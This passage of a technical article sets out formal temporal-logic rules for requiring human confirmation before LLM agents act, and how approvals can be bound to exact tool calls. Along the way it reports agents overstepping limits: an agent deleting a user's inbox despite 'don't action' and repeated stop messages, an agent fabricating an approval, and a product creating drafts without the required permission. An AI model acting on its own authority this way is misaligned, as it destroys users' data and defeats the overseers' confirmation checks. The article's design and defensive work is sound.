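# Formal rules for human confirmation in language-model agents

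## Agents, traces and the rule "confirm before acting"

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, running a command or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many people who run agents require the agent to ask a person first. A formal rule for human confirmation states that requirement precisely enough for a program to check it against a record of what the agent did. The subject draws on runtime verification, which checks running programs against logical specifications, and on research into how well people review the work of machines.

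An informal version of the rule failed in public in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can access their mail and files. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced her posts on his weblog, describes screenshots in which she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 while the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She stopped it by killing the processes on the Mac mini that hosted it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that she lost her entire inbox, but the agent itself said afterwards that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

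Yue attributed this to context compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the agent software replaces the older text with a summary. She wrote that the workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

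This cause is Yue's own account, and nobody has independently confirmed it. The press coverage repeats it from her posts and mentions no examination of the agent's logs, and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* allowed that the episode might not be real. Two details fit the account imperfectly. When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That answer is weak evidence, because her question had just restated the instruction. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she told a commenter that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's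 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

An experiment modelled on the incident shows that the mechanism she described can produce this behaviour. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction. They compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), then sent only neutral messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions, so the agent deleted mail in about 37% of the sessions that had lost it and 8% of those that had kept it. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions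 came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule outside the model

One response is to make sure the instruction survives compaction, which often drops it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks and found around a third of rules missing after the first compaction and around two thirds after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Wang and colleagues had some success with a second model that copies standing instructions into a separate list, which the software adds back after each compaction. On average, over 90% of instructions then survived, though the figure was 88% for those that restrict actions.

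An agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context. In another arm of the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted mail without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. In one case it asked for confirmation and called the deletion function at the same time, then went on to delete eight emails. A stronger model would probably do better than gpt-oss-120b, which dates from 2025. But an instruction in a prompt is one part of the model's input and only changes how likely each output is, so a user who relies on it depends on the model's behaviour at every step.

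The alternative is to put the check in ordinary software between the model and the action. The model can produce any text, but a deletion does not run unless the software finds an approval. The experiment had no such check, so a deletion call ran as soon as the agent made it.

The security documentation of OpenClaw, in a copy from May 2026, makes the same distinction. It describes guardrails in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as "soft guidance only" and leaves hard enforcement to mechanisms such as tool policy and "exec approvals", a setting that holds back a command until the operator agrees. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the machine that would run the command enforces this setting, and if the software cannot prompt anyone, the command is denied by default. However, the setting itself is off by default, so commands on the host run without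 approval prompts. The documentation calls this an intentional choice for a trusted single operator. Yue's screenshots show the agent deleting mail through shell commands, which exec approvals cover. None of the reports gives her settings, and the defaults in February may have differed from those in May.

The same division may have affected her attempts to stop the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports readers' claim that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. PC Gamer noticed that Yue tried several variations but never the word on its own. If the readers were right, "stop" alone would have made the software abort the task, while "Stop don't do anything" was passed to the model as ordinary input.

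### Tool calls and traces

A model acts on the world through tool calls, which a check outside the model can inspect. In a tool call, the model asks to run a named function with given arguments, for example delete_email with the identifier of a message, and the surrounding software decides what to do with the request. A call's dispatch is the moment the software hands it over for execution. A call that the software refuses has no effect, so a confirmation rule has to govern dispatches but need not cover calls the model only proposes.

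The time-ordered record of these events is the trace. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the usual formal starting point. It treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from its tools, and a safety property as a logical formula that the resulting trace satisfies or violates. For confirmation rules, the trace must record the agent's actions and also the results that tools return, the requests for approval, and people's decisions on those requests. Each recorded decision is a confirmation event.

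"Do not delete anything until I approve" can be an instruction or a property. An instruction is text for a model to read, and the user finds out what it achieved by watching. The same words can also define a property, which is a function that takes a trace and returns true or false. Its value does not depend on whether the model read the instruction, lost it in a summary or misunderstood it. The software can also store the trace outside the model's context window, as OpenClaw does by writing session transcripts to files on disk.

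Enforcing a property takes a monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows and allows or refuses each proposed call. Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of runtime checking the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents. Someone also has to write the property correctly, which is hard. On one benchmark that the survey cites, language models translated English requirements into a formal planning notation, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Confirmation rules use a different logic, so those percentages do not apply directly to them, but a formula in that logic can also be well formed and resemble the English sentence while permitting things that its author meant to forbid.

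### Four operators

Linear temporal logic expresses such properties by adding operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). Its basic statements are true or false of a single event. Here "delete" is true of an event that dispatches a deletion, and "confirm" of a confirmation event. Four operators are enough for confirmation rules. In their definitions, the events of a trace are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φ and ψ stand for any statements.

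| Operator | Reading | True at event i when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ is true at event i and at every later event | G ¬delete: from here on, no event is a deletion |
| O φ | once in the past | φ is true at event i or at some earlier event | O confirm: someone has confirmed something by now |
| Y φ | previously | there is an event i − 1 and φ is true at it | Y confirm: the event just before this one is a confirmation |
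| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at event i or some earlier event, and φ is true at every event after that one, up to and including i | ¬stop S confirm: there has been a confirmation, and no "stop" after it |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at event 1. Only G refers to the future. O, Y and S refer to events that have already happened, which suits a monitor because it must allow or refuse each call before the session ends. If a rule has the form G(action → condition) and the condition uses only O, Y and S, the monitor can decide every call from the record so far.

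### The simplest confirmation rule

Take a company whose agent pays supplier invoices. It reads incoming invoices, looks up the supplier and makes payments with the call pay(payee, account, amount, invoice). The arguments are the name of the supplier, the bank account that receives the money, the sum, and the number of the invoice. The company wants a person to confirm before money leaves. The most direct translation into the logic is

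G(pay → O confirm)

where "pay" is true of any event that dispatches a pay call. In words: at every event, if the event is a payment, then a confirmation has occurred at or before it. Events that are not payments satisfy the part in brackets automatically. If the agent tries to pay before anyone has confirmed anything, the condition is false and the monitor refuses the call.

Even this crude rule has some value. The scripted user in the experiment by Wang and colleagues never approved a deletion, so a monitor enforcing the same formula with "delete" in place of "pay" would have blocked every unauthorized deletion, provided that only the user's decisions counted as confirmations. It would have done so even when the summary had lost the instruction.

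The trouble starts with the first genuine approval. In the following session a person approves one small payment.

| Event | What the trace records | O confirm | pay → O confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool result: invoice 1041 from Halden Paper, €420 | false | true |
| 2 | Approval request for invoice 1041 | false | true |
| 3 | Confirmation by the finance officer | true | true |
| 4 | Dispatch of pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1041) | true | true |
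| 5 | Tool result: invoice 1042 from Halden Paper, €42,000 | true | true |
| 6 | Dispatch of pay(Halden Paper, account ending 3095, €42,000, 1042) | true | true |

The trace satisfies the rule even though nobody confirmed the payment at event 6, which is a hundred times larger than the first and goes to a different bank account. This is because "O confirm" can change from false to true but never back, so after one confirmation the condition is true of every later payment, whatever its arguments. The formula is therefore equivalent to a much weaker requirement, that no payment comes before the first confirmation. A monitor for it only has to store one bit, whether a confirmation has occurred yet, and after the first "yes" it will never block anything again. The confirmation need not even concern a payment. If the officer starts the morning by agreeing that the agent may read the new invoices,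 and the software records that agreement as a confirmation, every payment of the session satisfies the rule.

The same thing could have happened with Yue's inbox. According to Tom's Hardware, she gave her instruction while the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts. The reports do not say whether she had approved any of that work in the same session. If she had, the rule G(delete → O confirm) would have been true throughout the deletion of her mail, and a monitor enforcing it would have allowed every command.

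What the person who asks for "confirm before acting" has in mind is closer to "confirm this payment, shortly before it, knowing what it is". The formula leaves out nearly all of that, and the omissions raise five questions that a better rule has to answer:

- Who confirmed? An approval in the trace might come from the finance officer, from anyone who can write in the same chat, or from the agent. In one of the failures that Wang and colleagues recorded, the agent generated a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email.
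- What did they confirm? The officer at event 3 was answering a request about invoice 1041, but the statement "confirm" has no place for a payee, an account or an amount.
- When? A "yes" on Monday still satisfies the rule on Friday, by which time the company may be disputing the invoice.
- For how many payments? One approval might reasonably cover a batch of twelve invoices if the officer was asked about twelve. Under the simplest rule it covers any number.
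- On what information? The request may have shown the officer a supplier's name and a sum but no account number. It may also have shown everything and been the sixtieth request that day, when approval fatigue makes a click without reading more likely; the trace would contain the same entry in either case.

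## What counts as a confirmation event

The formula G(pay → O confirm) treats a confirmation as a single fact, true or false, with nothing inside it. A more useful definition is a sequence of four linked entries in the trace:

1. Request: the model proposes a tool call, and the software stores the call under an identifier instead of dispatching it.
2. Display: the software shows the request to a person and records what it showed.
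3. Decision: the person answers, and the software records the answer under the same identifier.
4. Dispatch: the software hands the call over for execution and cites the request that authorized it.

The decision is the confirmation event, but it authorizes a payment only through its links to the other three entries. In the logic, the rule becomes

G(pay → ∃r (cites(r) ∧ O(approve(r) ∧ O(display(r) ∧ O request(r)))))

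where r stands for a request identifier, "∃r" means "there is a request r such that" and "∧" means "and". In words, every payment must cite a request that the model made, the software then displayed and a person then approved.

The trace of the earlier Halden Paper session now fails at both payments. The first fails because the trace has no display entry, and the second because nobody approved a request for it. The formula is still incomplete because it would be true if the second payment cited the first request. A full rule must also compare the arguments of the two calls.

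Agent software already supports much of this sequence. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, a run that reaches a sensitive call records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The developer's application approves or rejects the pending item and then resumes the same run. OpenAI contrasts this with starting a new user turn. The model has to interpret a "yes" typed as a new turn, whereas a decision on a pending item goes to software that tracks which call is waiting. OpenAI's listed steps don't include display, so the developer has to record it separately.

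Products also differ in how they match a decision to its request. LangChain's widely used framework for building agents offers two modes. In the default mode, the software lists all the calls that need review, and the application must return the reviewer's decisions in the same order. If a reviewer approves one call and rejects another, but the application returns the decisions in the wrong order, the approval applies to the rejected call, and the trace still shows two genuine decisions. In the other mode, each decision includes the identifier of its request. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

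### The fields of a decision record

A monitor can check the sequence only if the decision record holds enough information. Eight fields seem necessary.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | R-17 | A "yes" attaches to whichever request happens to be waiting |
| Action | pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1041) | The record proves that someone agreed, but not to what |
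| Approver | The finance officer's login | Anyone who can answer passes for the officer |
| Approver's authority | May approve payments up to €5,000 on this date | A real person with no right to release the money can release it |
| Decision | Approve | Any answer, including a refusal, looks like a confirmation |
| Time | 09:14 | The monitor cannot tell how old the approval is |
| Expiry | 09:29 | The approval stays usable after circumstances have changed |
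| Reference to what was shown | Stored copy of the approval screen | Nobody can establish later whether the officer saw the account number |

The record needs a separate field for the officer's authority because that authority can change. If the officer moves to another department in June, an auditor in July has to know what the officer was allowed to approve in May. If the record held only a name, the auditor would have to rely on the current list of permissions.

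*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) adds a requirement for the record as a whole. It should let a third party who has only the approver's public key (the published half of a cryptographic key pair) verify that the approver's device signed the specific request. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's steps, and by their reading of the programming interfaces, none produces such a record. They built a system that does, so they have some interest in this result, but others can check the interfaces. A company that only needs to constrain its own agent can probably rely on an ordinary log that the agent cannot change. The signature matters more in a dispute, for example with a bank that doubts the company's log. Even then, it proves only that the device signed the request. Whether the person saw the request depends on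 the software that displayed it, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge.

### A channel the agent cannot write to

An agent that can write to the record can fill in all eight fields itself. A monitor that looked for approvals in the conversation might have accepted the imitation approval from the inbox experiment. The usual remedy is to let only the software that receives the person's click or signature create confirmation events, and to keep that software out of the agent's reach.

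Kodathala and colleagues base their test for confirmation on two-factor login. If a user types a password and a one-time code into the same fraudulent page, the two factors protect them no better than one. Likewise, an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent could not produce that approval. The researchers define the agent's reach to include its memory, its tools, the machine it runs on, any credentials stored there and every channel it reads or writes, including the chat with its user. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in that chat fails the test because the agent writes the question and can also write where the answer arrives. A code generator on the agent's machine also fails.

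Read strictly, the test requires a separate device, such as the approver's phone. But Kodathala and colleagues found that a second device had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. Their experiments used scripted trials, simulated approvers and language models, with no human participants. They suggest that a local dialog box is good enough as long as the agent cannot control the program that displays it, which is hard to guarantee when the agent has unrestricted command-line access to the same machine.

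Moving the decision out of the chat can also produce an event that is easily mistaken for a confirmation. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has a mode that sends the user to a web page for interactions such as payments, so that the data stays out of the model's context. According to the documentation for the protocol's Python software, an "accept" in this mode means that the user agreed to open the page. The user then acts on the page separately, and a later notification marks the interaction as complete. A developer who logged the "accept" as an approval would record a confirmation that nobody had given. The field that links the interaction to the request that triggered it is optional, so the developer has to remember to fill it in.

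The label "user" on a message can mislead too. When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the first agent's instruction appears as the user's message in the second agent's transcript. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its coding agent, explains that such tasks "look fully authorized" for this reason, so Anthropic checks them at the moment of delegation. A trace has to record the actual author of each message, because a monitor that relies on the label would accept a model's text as a person's decision.

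### Hard cases

A monitor should ignore a statement such as "the user approved this payment" when the agent writes it in the explanation attached to a tool call. If the statement is true, the trace already contains the user's decision. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the transcript before its classifier, a model that judges whether to allow an action, reads it. Otherwise the agent could argue that the user "implicitly approved it earlier".

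Ambiguous replies are harder to handle because they come from the right person through a proper channel. For example, the agent asks "Shall I pay invoice 1041? And should I archive last month's invoices?", and the officer replies "ok". It is unclear whether the reply covers one question or both. If the model guessed, it would often be right, but it would be deciding what the officer had confirmed. The safe response is to record no confirmation and ask the two questions separately. LangChain prevents this ambiguity by requiring a separate decision for each waiting call, though this adds a click.

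An officer's first instruction, such as "pay the Halden Paper invoice", does not count as confirmation, because it came before there was any request to confirm and left the agent to choose the account number and amount. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that user prompts are rarely precise enough to serve as the standard against which software checks an agent's actions. Anthropic's classifier similarly treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A company could reasonably accept an instruction that states every argument, but it should then describe its rule as one about authorization in general, not as confirmation before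 each payment.

At least one product has inferred permission in this way despite a setting that suggests it would ask. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude then created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt, but the log entry is better evidence than a model's account of its own behaviour. Creating a draft is also a mild case, since the user can delete it.

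A lack of response should count as neither approval nor refusal. The Model Context Protocol (2025) separates three responses to a request for input: accept, decline and cancel. "Cancel" covers a user who closes the dialog or presses Escape without choosing. A request that times out belongs with "cancel", and the call should stay blocked. In its advice on cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to "fail closed" if review times out, which means refusing the action by default. The trace should still distinguish a time-out from a refusal, because the agent can reasonably ask again after a time-out, whereas a second request after a refusal deserves some suspicion. Some organizations let silence count as consent, for example when a payment goes ahead unless someone objects within a day. This is a veto rule, which gives weaker protection than a confirmation rule because it also allows payments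 that nobody has looked at.

Approving a plan is a decision, but what it confirms depends on how specific the plan is. If the plan lists twelve payments with their accounts and amounts, the officer has in effect answered twelve requests at once, and each payment can cite its own line. If the plan reads "pay this week's invoices from known suppliers", the officer has issued a grant, and the agent will fill in the details later. A monitor cannot check a payment against that sentence unless someone first turns "this week" and "known suppliers" into conditions that software can evaluate.

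An approver may also change the request. In LangChain's framework, a reviewer can approve a call as proposed, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond directly. If the officer changes €420 to €240, the record needs both versions, with the approval attached to the edited one. LangChain warns that a large edit can lead the model to reconsider and perhaps run the tool more than once. If the agent then proposes the original €420, that is a new request and needs its own decision. Editing also makes the officer partly responsible for the payment's content, so a company that requires two people should send the edited version to someone else.

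LangChain intends the "respond" option for tools that put a question to the user, and the software passes the reviewer's message to the model as the result of a successful call. If the officer typed "no, don't pay this" there, the tool would not run, but the agent might continue as if the payment had gone through.

Confirmations from people without authority have already caused damage. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. The agent had not established whether this person was entitled to confirm it. Software can make this check by looking up the approver's login in a list of permissions that the agent cannot edit.

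The same case shows why the requester and the approver may need to be different people. On a personal computer they are usually the same person, which works because the confirmation is meant to catch the agent's mistakes. A company's payment rule is also meant to catch mistakes and fraud by employees. Suppose an employee tells the agent to pay an invoice and then approves the agent's request. The trace shows an agent as the requester and a human as the approver, but one person controlled both steps. The record therefore needs to name the person the agent acted for, and the rule must require a different person to approve.

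The last case is a denial followed by a reworded request. The officer refuses the Halden payment, and a minute later the agent proposes it again with a better explanation. Under the formula, this is a new request that needs its own approval, but an agent that can ask without limit may eventually get a "yes". According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and brings in a person after three consecutive denials or twenty in total. A classifier issues those denials, but the same limit would work for human approvers. The rules that Kodathala and colleagues propose would merge duplicate requests and lock out an agent after repeated denials.

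A "no" can also mean more than one thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that permission systems should distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. The officer may mean "not to that account" or "do not pay Halden at all while we dispute the invoice". A record with a single value for "reject" loses this difference. The broader refusal is also harder to enforce, because it must be stated in terms a monitor can check, such as the supplier's name and an end date.

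### How current products ask

Wang, Li and Tian examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask a person to approve actions while the agent runs. Most ask about one command or call at a time. By default, Claude Code asks about each shell command, the general-purpose agent Manus about each terminal command, and ChatGPT's Actions feature about each call to an outside service. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs operations freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the system, and asks only when an operation would go beyond it.

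The most common set of answers is yes, no, and a "yes" that the product saves, such as Claude Code's "always allow". The saved "yes" is a grant, because it covers calls the agent has not yet proposed. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gives administrators four levels: allow, warn, require a further authentication step, and deny. Devin lets the reviewer attach comments to an approval.

Products also differ in what they display. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus show prompts that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, so a reference to what was shown would carry almost no information. Claude Code shows the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people cannot. The most informative displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after a change, appear with file edits and code reviews, which are less common than prompts about single commands.

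The survey compares products by what they ask about, at what granularity, when they ask, which answers they allow, how they limit fatigue and what information they provide. It does not compare the approver's identity and authority, the approval's expiry or the link between decision and dispatch. Fifteen products have an approval step, but the survey therefore does not establish how many keep a record that a confirmation rule could use.

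Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four asked the user for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without the permission that ChatGPT requires elsewhere. These products change quickly, so these findings may be out of date.

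### Whether an automated approver counts

Several products now let a model answer the approval request. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier evaluates shell commands and other risky calls before they run, and Anthropic describes it as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". Codex has a comparable automatic review, which is off by default and covers every tool in the session once the user turns it on, according to Michael and Roesner. OpenAI's documents differ on who may approve. The definition of human review in *Guardrails and human review* allows "a person or policy" to decide, while in *Human-in-the-loop* the run pauses until a person does. The sample program in *Guardrails and human review* prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending item itself, presumably as a placeholder for a real interface. Its trace would show an approval before the dispatch, although no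 person took part.

One position is that a classifier can satisfy the rule if it is independent of the agent, because the point of asking is to put a check between the agent's proposal and its effect, and the check matters more than who performs it. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent cannot persuade it with explanations, and it is not subject to approval fatigue. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that permission systems should be able to decide on the user's behalf because automation is a large part of what agents are for. They surveyed 205 users and designed a model that predicts users' permission decisions.

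Wang, Li and Tian take the opposite position. They argue that some decisions depend on facts only the user has, such as a supplier dispute the agent hasn't been told about, and that a more capable model would still lack those facts. They also argue that an attacker who can manipulate the agent with planted text may be able to manipulate the reviewing model in the same way. Removing tool results from the classifier's input, as Anthropic does, partly answers this second objection, because planted text usually arrives in tool results. The first objection fits Anthropic's finding that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. Anthropic also advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

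They also point out that none of the 21 products relied on a model to infer what the user intended. This argument is weaker now that Claude Code's auto mode does something close to that, since its classifier judges each action against the user's messages.

The disagreement depends on what the rule is for. If the company wants to catch wrong payments, a sufficiently accurate classifier would be an acceptable approver. If it wants the officer's consent, or a named person to answer for the payment, accuracy is irrelevant, because even a perfect prediction of the officer's decision is not that decision, and a classifier cannot hold the authority that the record requires.

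A classifier's approval does not satisfy a rule that requires human confirmation. A company that would accept a classifier's approval should write "independent reviewer" in the rule, and can then argue openly about the classifier's accuracy. In either case, the approver field should record whether a person or a program decided, so that the monitor can evaluate approve_human(r) and approve_auto(r) as separate statements. The user should also be able to see which one decided, but could not when Claude created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval".

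## Tying an approval to one exact action

The formula with request identifiers still lets one payment cite the approval of another. The repair is to put the action itself into the rule. For every action a,

G(exec(a) → O confirm(a))

where a stands for a complete tool call, including the value of every argument. The statement exec(a) is true of an event that dispatches exactly that call, and confirm(a) is true of a decision that approves a request for exactly that call.

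"For every action a" turns the rule into a family of formulas, one for each possible call, and the number of possible payments has no limit. A monitor can check the rule without going through every formula. It keeps a set of the calls that people have approved and looks up each call the agent proposes. In the Halden Paper session, the set contains one payment of €420 to the account ending 7710, so the monitor refuses the €42,000 payment, which the simplest rule allowed.

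*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same device for company travel rules. One rule requires an agent to check the distance between two cities before it books travel between them. Linear temporal logic has no variables for cities, so *MENTOR* attaches the pair of cities to each basic statement and tracks every pair separately. A distance check for Toronto–Chicago then does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. Omitting the cities could also wrongly block bookings. Another rule forbids flights under 500 km, and without the cities, one short distance would rule out every later flight.

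### Four grades of binding

Software can compare an approved call with a dispatched call in more or less detail. Let k be a function that keeps the part of a call that the approval covers and discards the rest. For every action a, the rule becomes

G(exec(a) → O ∃b (confirm(b) ∧ k(b) = k(a)))

Each dispatched call must match some approved call b on everything that k keeps. If k keeps the whole call, this is the bound rule. The table shows four choices of k, each with a payment that it wrongly allows.

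| Binding | What k keeps | What the officer approved | What then passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Nothing except the session | Archiving last month's invoices | pay(Halden Paper, account ending 3095, €42,000, 1042) |
| Tool name | pay | pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1041) | pay(Brandt Freight, account ending 5528, €18,000, 2207) |
| Selected arguments | pay, payee, amount | pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1041) | pay(Halden Paper, account ending 3095, €420, 1041) |
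| All arguments | The whole call | pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1041) | Only the same payment, though possibly more than once |

The first two are easy to build by accident, though few people would defend them. For example, a program that stores "approved: yes" with a run of the agent ties the approval to the session.

Binding an approval to selected arguments leaves the agent free to change the others. If the approval covers only the payee and amount, which an accountant would look at first, the money can still go to the wrong account, because the supplier's name does not determine where it is sent. Adding the account number prevents this, but the agent can still pay the right sum against the wrong invoice. Invoice 1041 then stays unpaid in the books, and someone may pay it again. Someone therefore has to judge, separately for every tool, which arguments can do harm.

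It is easy to misjudge which fields an approval can leave out. A comment on a support ticket looks harmless, but in some systems it can trigger a bot. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires an explicit classification for every field of a call. The software rejects calls with unclassified fields, and a field is exempt from the check only if the developer has demonstrated that the receiving system treats it as inert. It seems better for a confirmation rule to work this way too, covering all arguments by default and leaving one out only with a reason.

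### How software makes and compares an action digest

Comparing two complete calls can be difficult because different programs may display the request and dispatch the call, hours may pass between those steps, and one call can be written in many ways. The usual solution is an action digest, which is a cryptographic hash of the call. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any sequence of bytes into 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same result, changing one byte gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. Comparing two digests is therefore equivalent, for practical purposes, to comparing the two inputs.

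For the Halden Paper payment, the procedure has six steps.

1. **Fill in defaults.** The model may leave out the currency because the pay function assumes euros. The software writes "EUR" into the call. Otherwise, a later change to the default would alter the payment while the text of the call stayed the same.
2. **Resolve names and paths.** The model wrote "Halden", and the software replaces this with the supplier's number in the company's records. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, file paths become absolute, symbolic links (file entries that point to other files) give way to their targets where the software can follow them, and a shell command becomes a list of separate arguments instead of one string.
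3. **Encode in a standard form.** The software writes the call as one fixed sequence of bytes.
4. **Hash.** It computes the SHA-256 digest of those bytes.
5. **Store.** It saves the digest with the request and keeps the full call beside it, because nobody can reconstruct the call from the digest. The officer's decision then refers to this digest.
6. **Recompute at dispatch.** Just before the call runs, the software repeats the first four steps on the call it is about to dispatch and compares the result with the stored digest. If they differ, it refuses.

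After the third step, the payment might look like this, with the account number shortened:

```
{"args":{"account":"...7710","amount":"420.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"1041","payee":"S-0088"},"tool":"pay"}
```

The encoding needs a specification because JSON, the text format in which most agents write tool calls, can represent the same data as many different byte sequences. AegisAgent's architecture decision record *ADR-0003* (2026) explains that programs differ in field order, white space, number formatting and how they write special characters. AegisAgent ties each approval to a SHA-256 hash of the exact action, and four separate programs, in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, must compute identical hashes. A common encoding is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts the fields, removes white space and prescribes how to write numbers.

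The final comparison can be a single line of code. Slides from UT Austin on authorization show it next to checks that the approval has not expired or been used before. The comparison should run immediately before dispatch, in code that every call must pass through, so that it does not depend on which screen the person used. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agent software in the TYPO3 web publishing system, describes a digest check that existed on only one of the approval screens. A second screen received no digest at all. The record also describes a failure in storing approvals. When the software could not save one, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it.

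An alternative is to run a stored copy of the call. In the system by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent sends only the request's identifier after approval, and a program outside the agent's reach runs the call it saved earlier. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest doesn't match the saved call's, nothing runs. A practical advantage is that the model never has to reproduce its call word for word.

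An approval tied to a hash covers only the details included in that hash. *Acta Signed Receipts* (IETF, 2026), a draft proposal for records of agent decisions, defines an action reference as the SHA-256 hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permission it requires and a timestamp. The hash omits the tool arguments. The reference is meant to let two policy programs recognize that they evaluated the same action, and it may be good enough for that, but a developer who used it to bind approvals would get something close to binding by tool name. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), also a draft, has the approver's key sign a hash of the complete action in standard form, along with a reference to the policy and a period of validity.

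Kodathala and colleagues include the user, the session and the agent in the digest along with the call, so the same payment in another session has a different digest and needs its own approval. They leave out the explanation that the agent attaches to the call, which the agent can reword without changing the payment.

### When two calls are the same

The first three steps define a function N that turns a call into its normal form. Two calls a and b count as the same if N(a) = N(b). Ideally, this would hold exactly when a and b have the same effect. How close N can come to this ideal depends on the kind of argument.

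Field order is easy to handle. A call has the same effect whether it lists the amount or the payee first, and sorting the fields removes the difference.

Numbers need more care. RFC 8785 writes the JSON numbers 200 and 200.00 identically, as 200, but it leaves text unchanged. If the tool takes the amount as a string, "200" and "200.00" therefore have different digests. Converting every string that looks like a number would fix this, but it would also treat versions 1.1 and 1.10 of a software package as the same. The conversion therefore has to depend on the argument's type, which the tool's definition must state. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Kodathala and colleagues examined, represents an amount as a single integer field. Counting in cents avoids decimals, though anyone reading the record must know that 42000 means €420.

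"Halden", "Halden Paper" and "supplier 88" are the same payee only if the company's supplier list maps all three to the same entry. If the software hashes the alias, two requests for the same payment that use different aliases get different digests, and an edit to the list could redirect an approved payment without changing its digest. Resolving the alias before hashing solves both problems, but an error in the list can still produce the wrong payee.

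Commands that name a script are the hardest case. An agent asks to run "sh month_end.sh" and the officer approves. If someone edits the file before dispatch, the command's text stays the same but its effect changes. The digest can include a hash of the script's contents, and Santos-Grueiro's design goes in this direction by treating shell text, file contents and database queries as carrying effects. But the script may still read other files or call a service whose answers change. Identical calls can therefore have different effects, which requires a separate rule for what cancels an approval.

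Different commands can also have the same effect. One may delete a folder, and another may delete each file in it and then remove the empty folder. Some N might give these two commands the same normal form, but no N can do this for every equivalent pair while keeping all other commands distinct. If one could, comparing normal forms would decide whether any two shell commands do the same thing. A classic result in computability theory is that no program can decide this for every pair of programs.

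So N will make errors, which come in two kinds:

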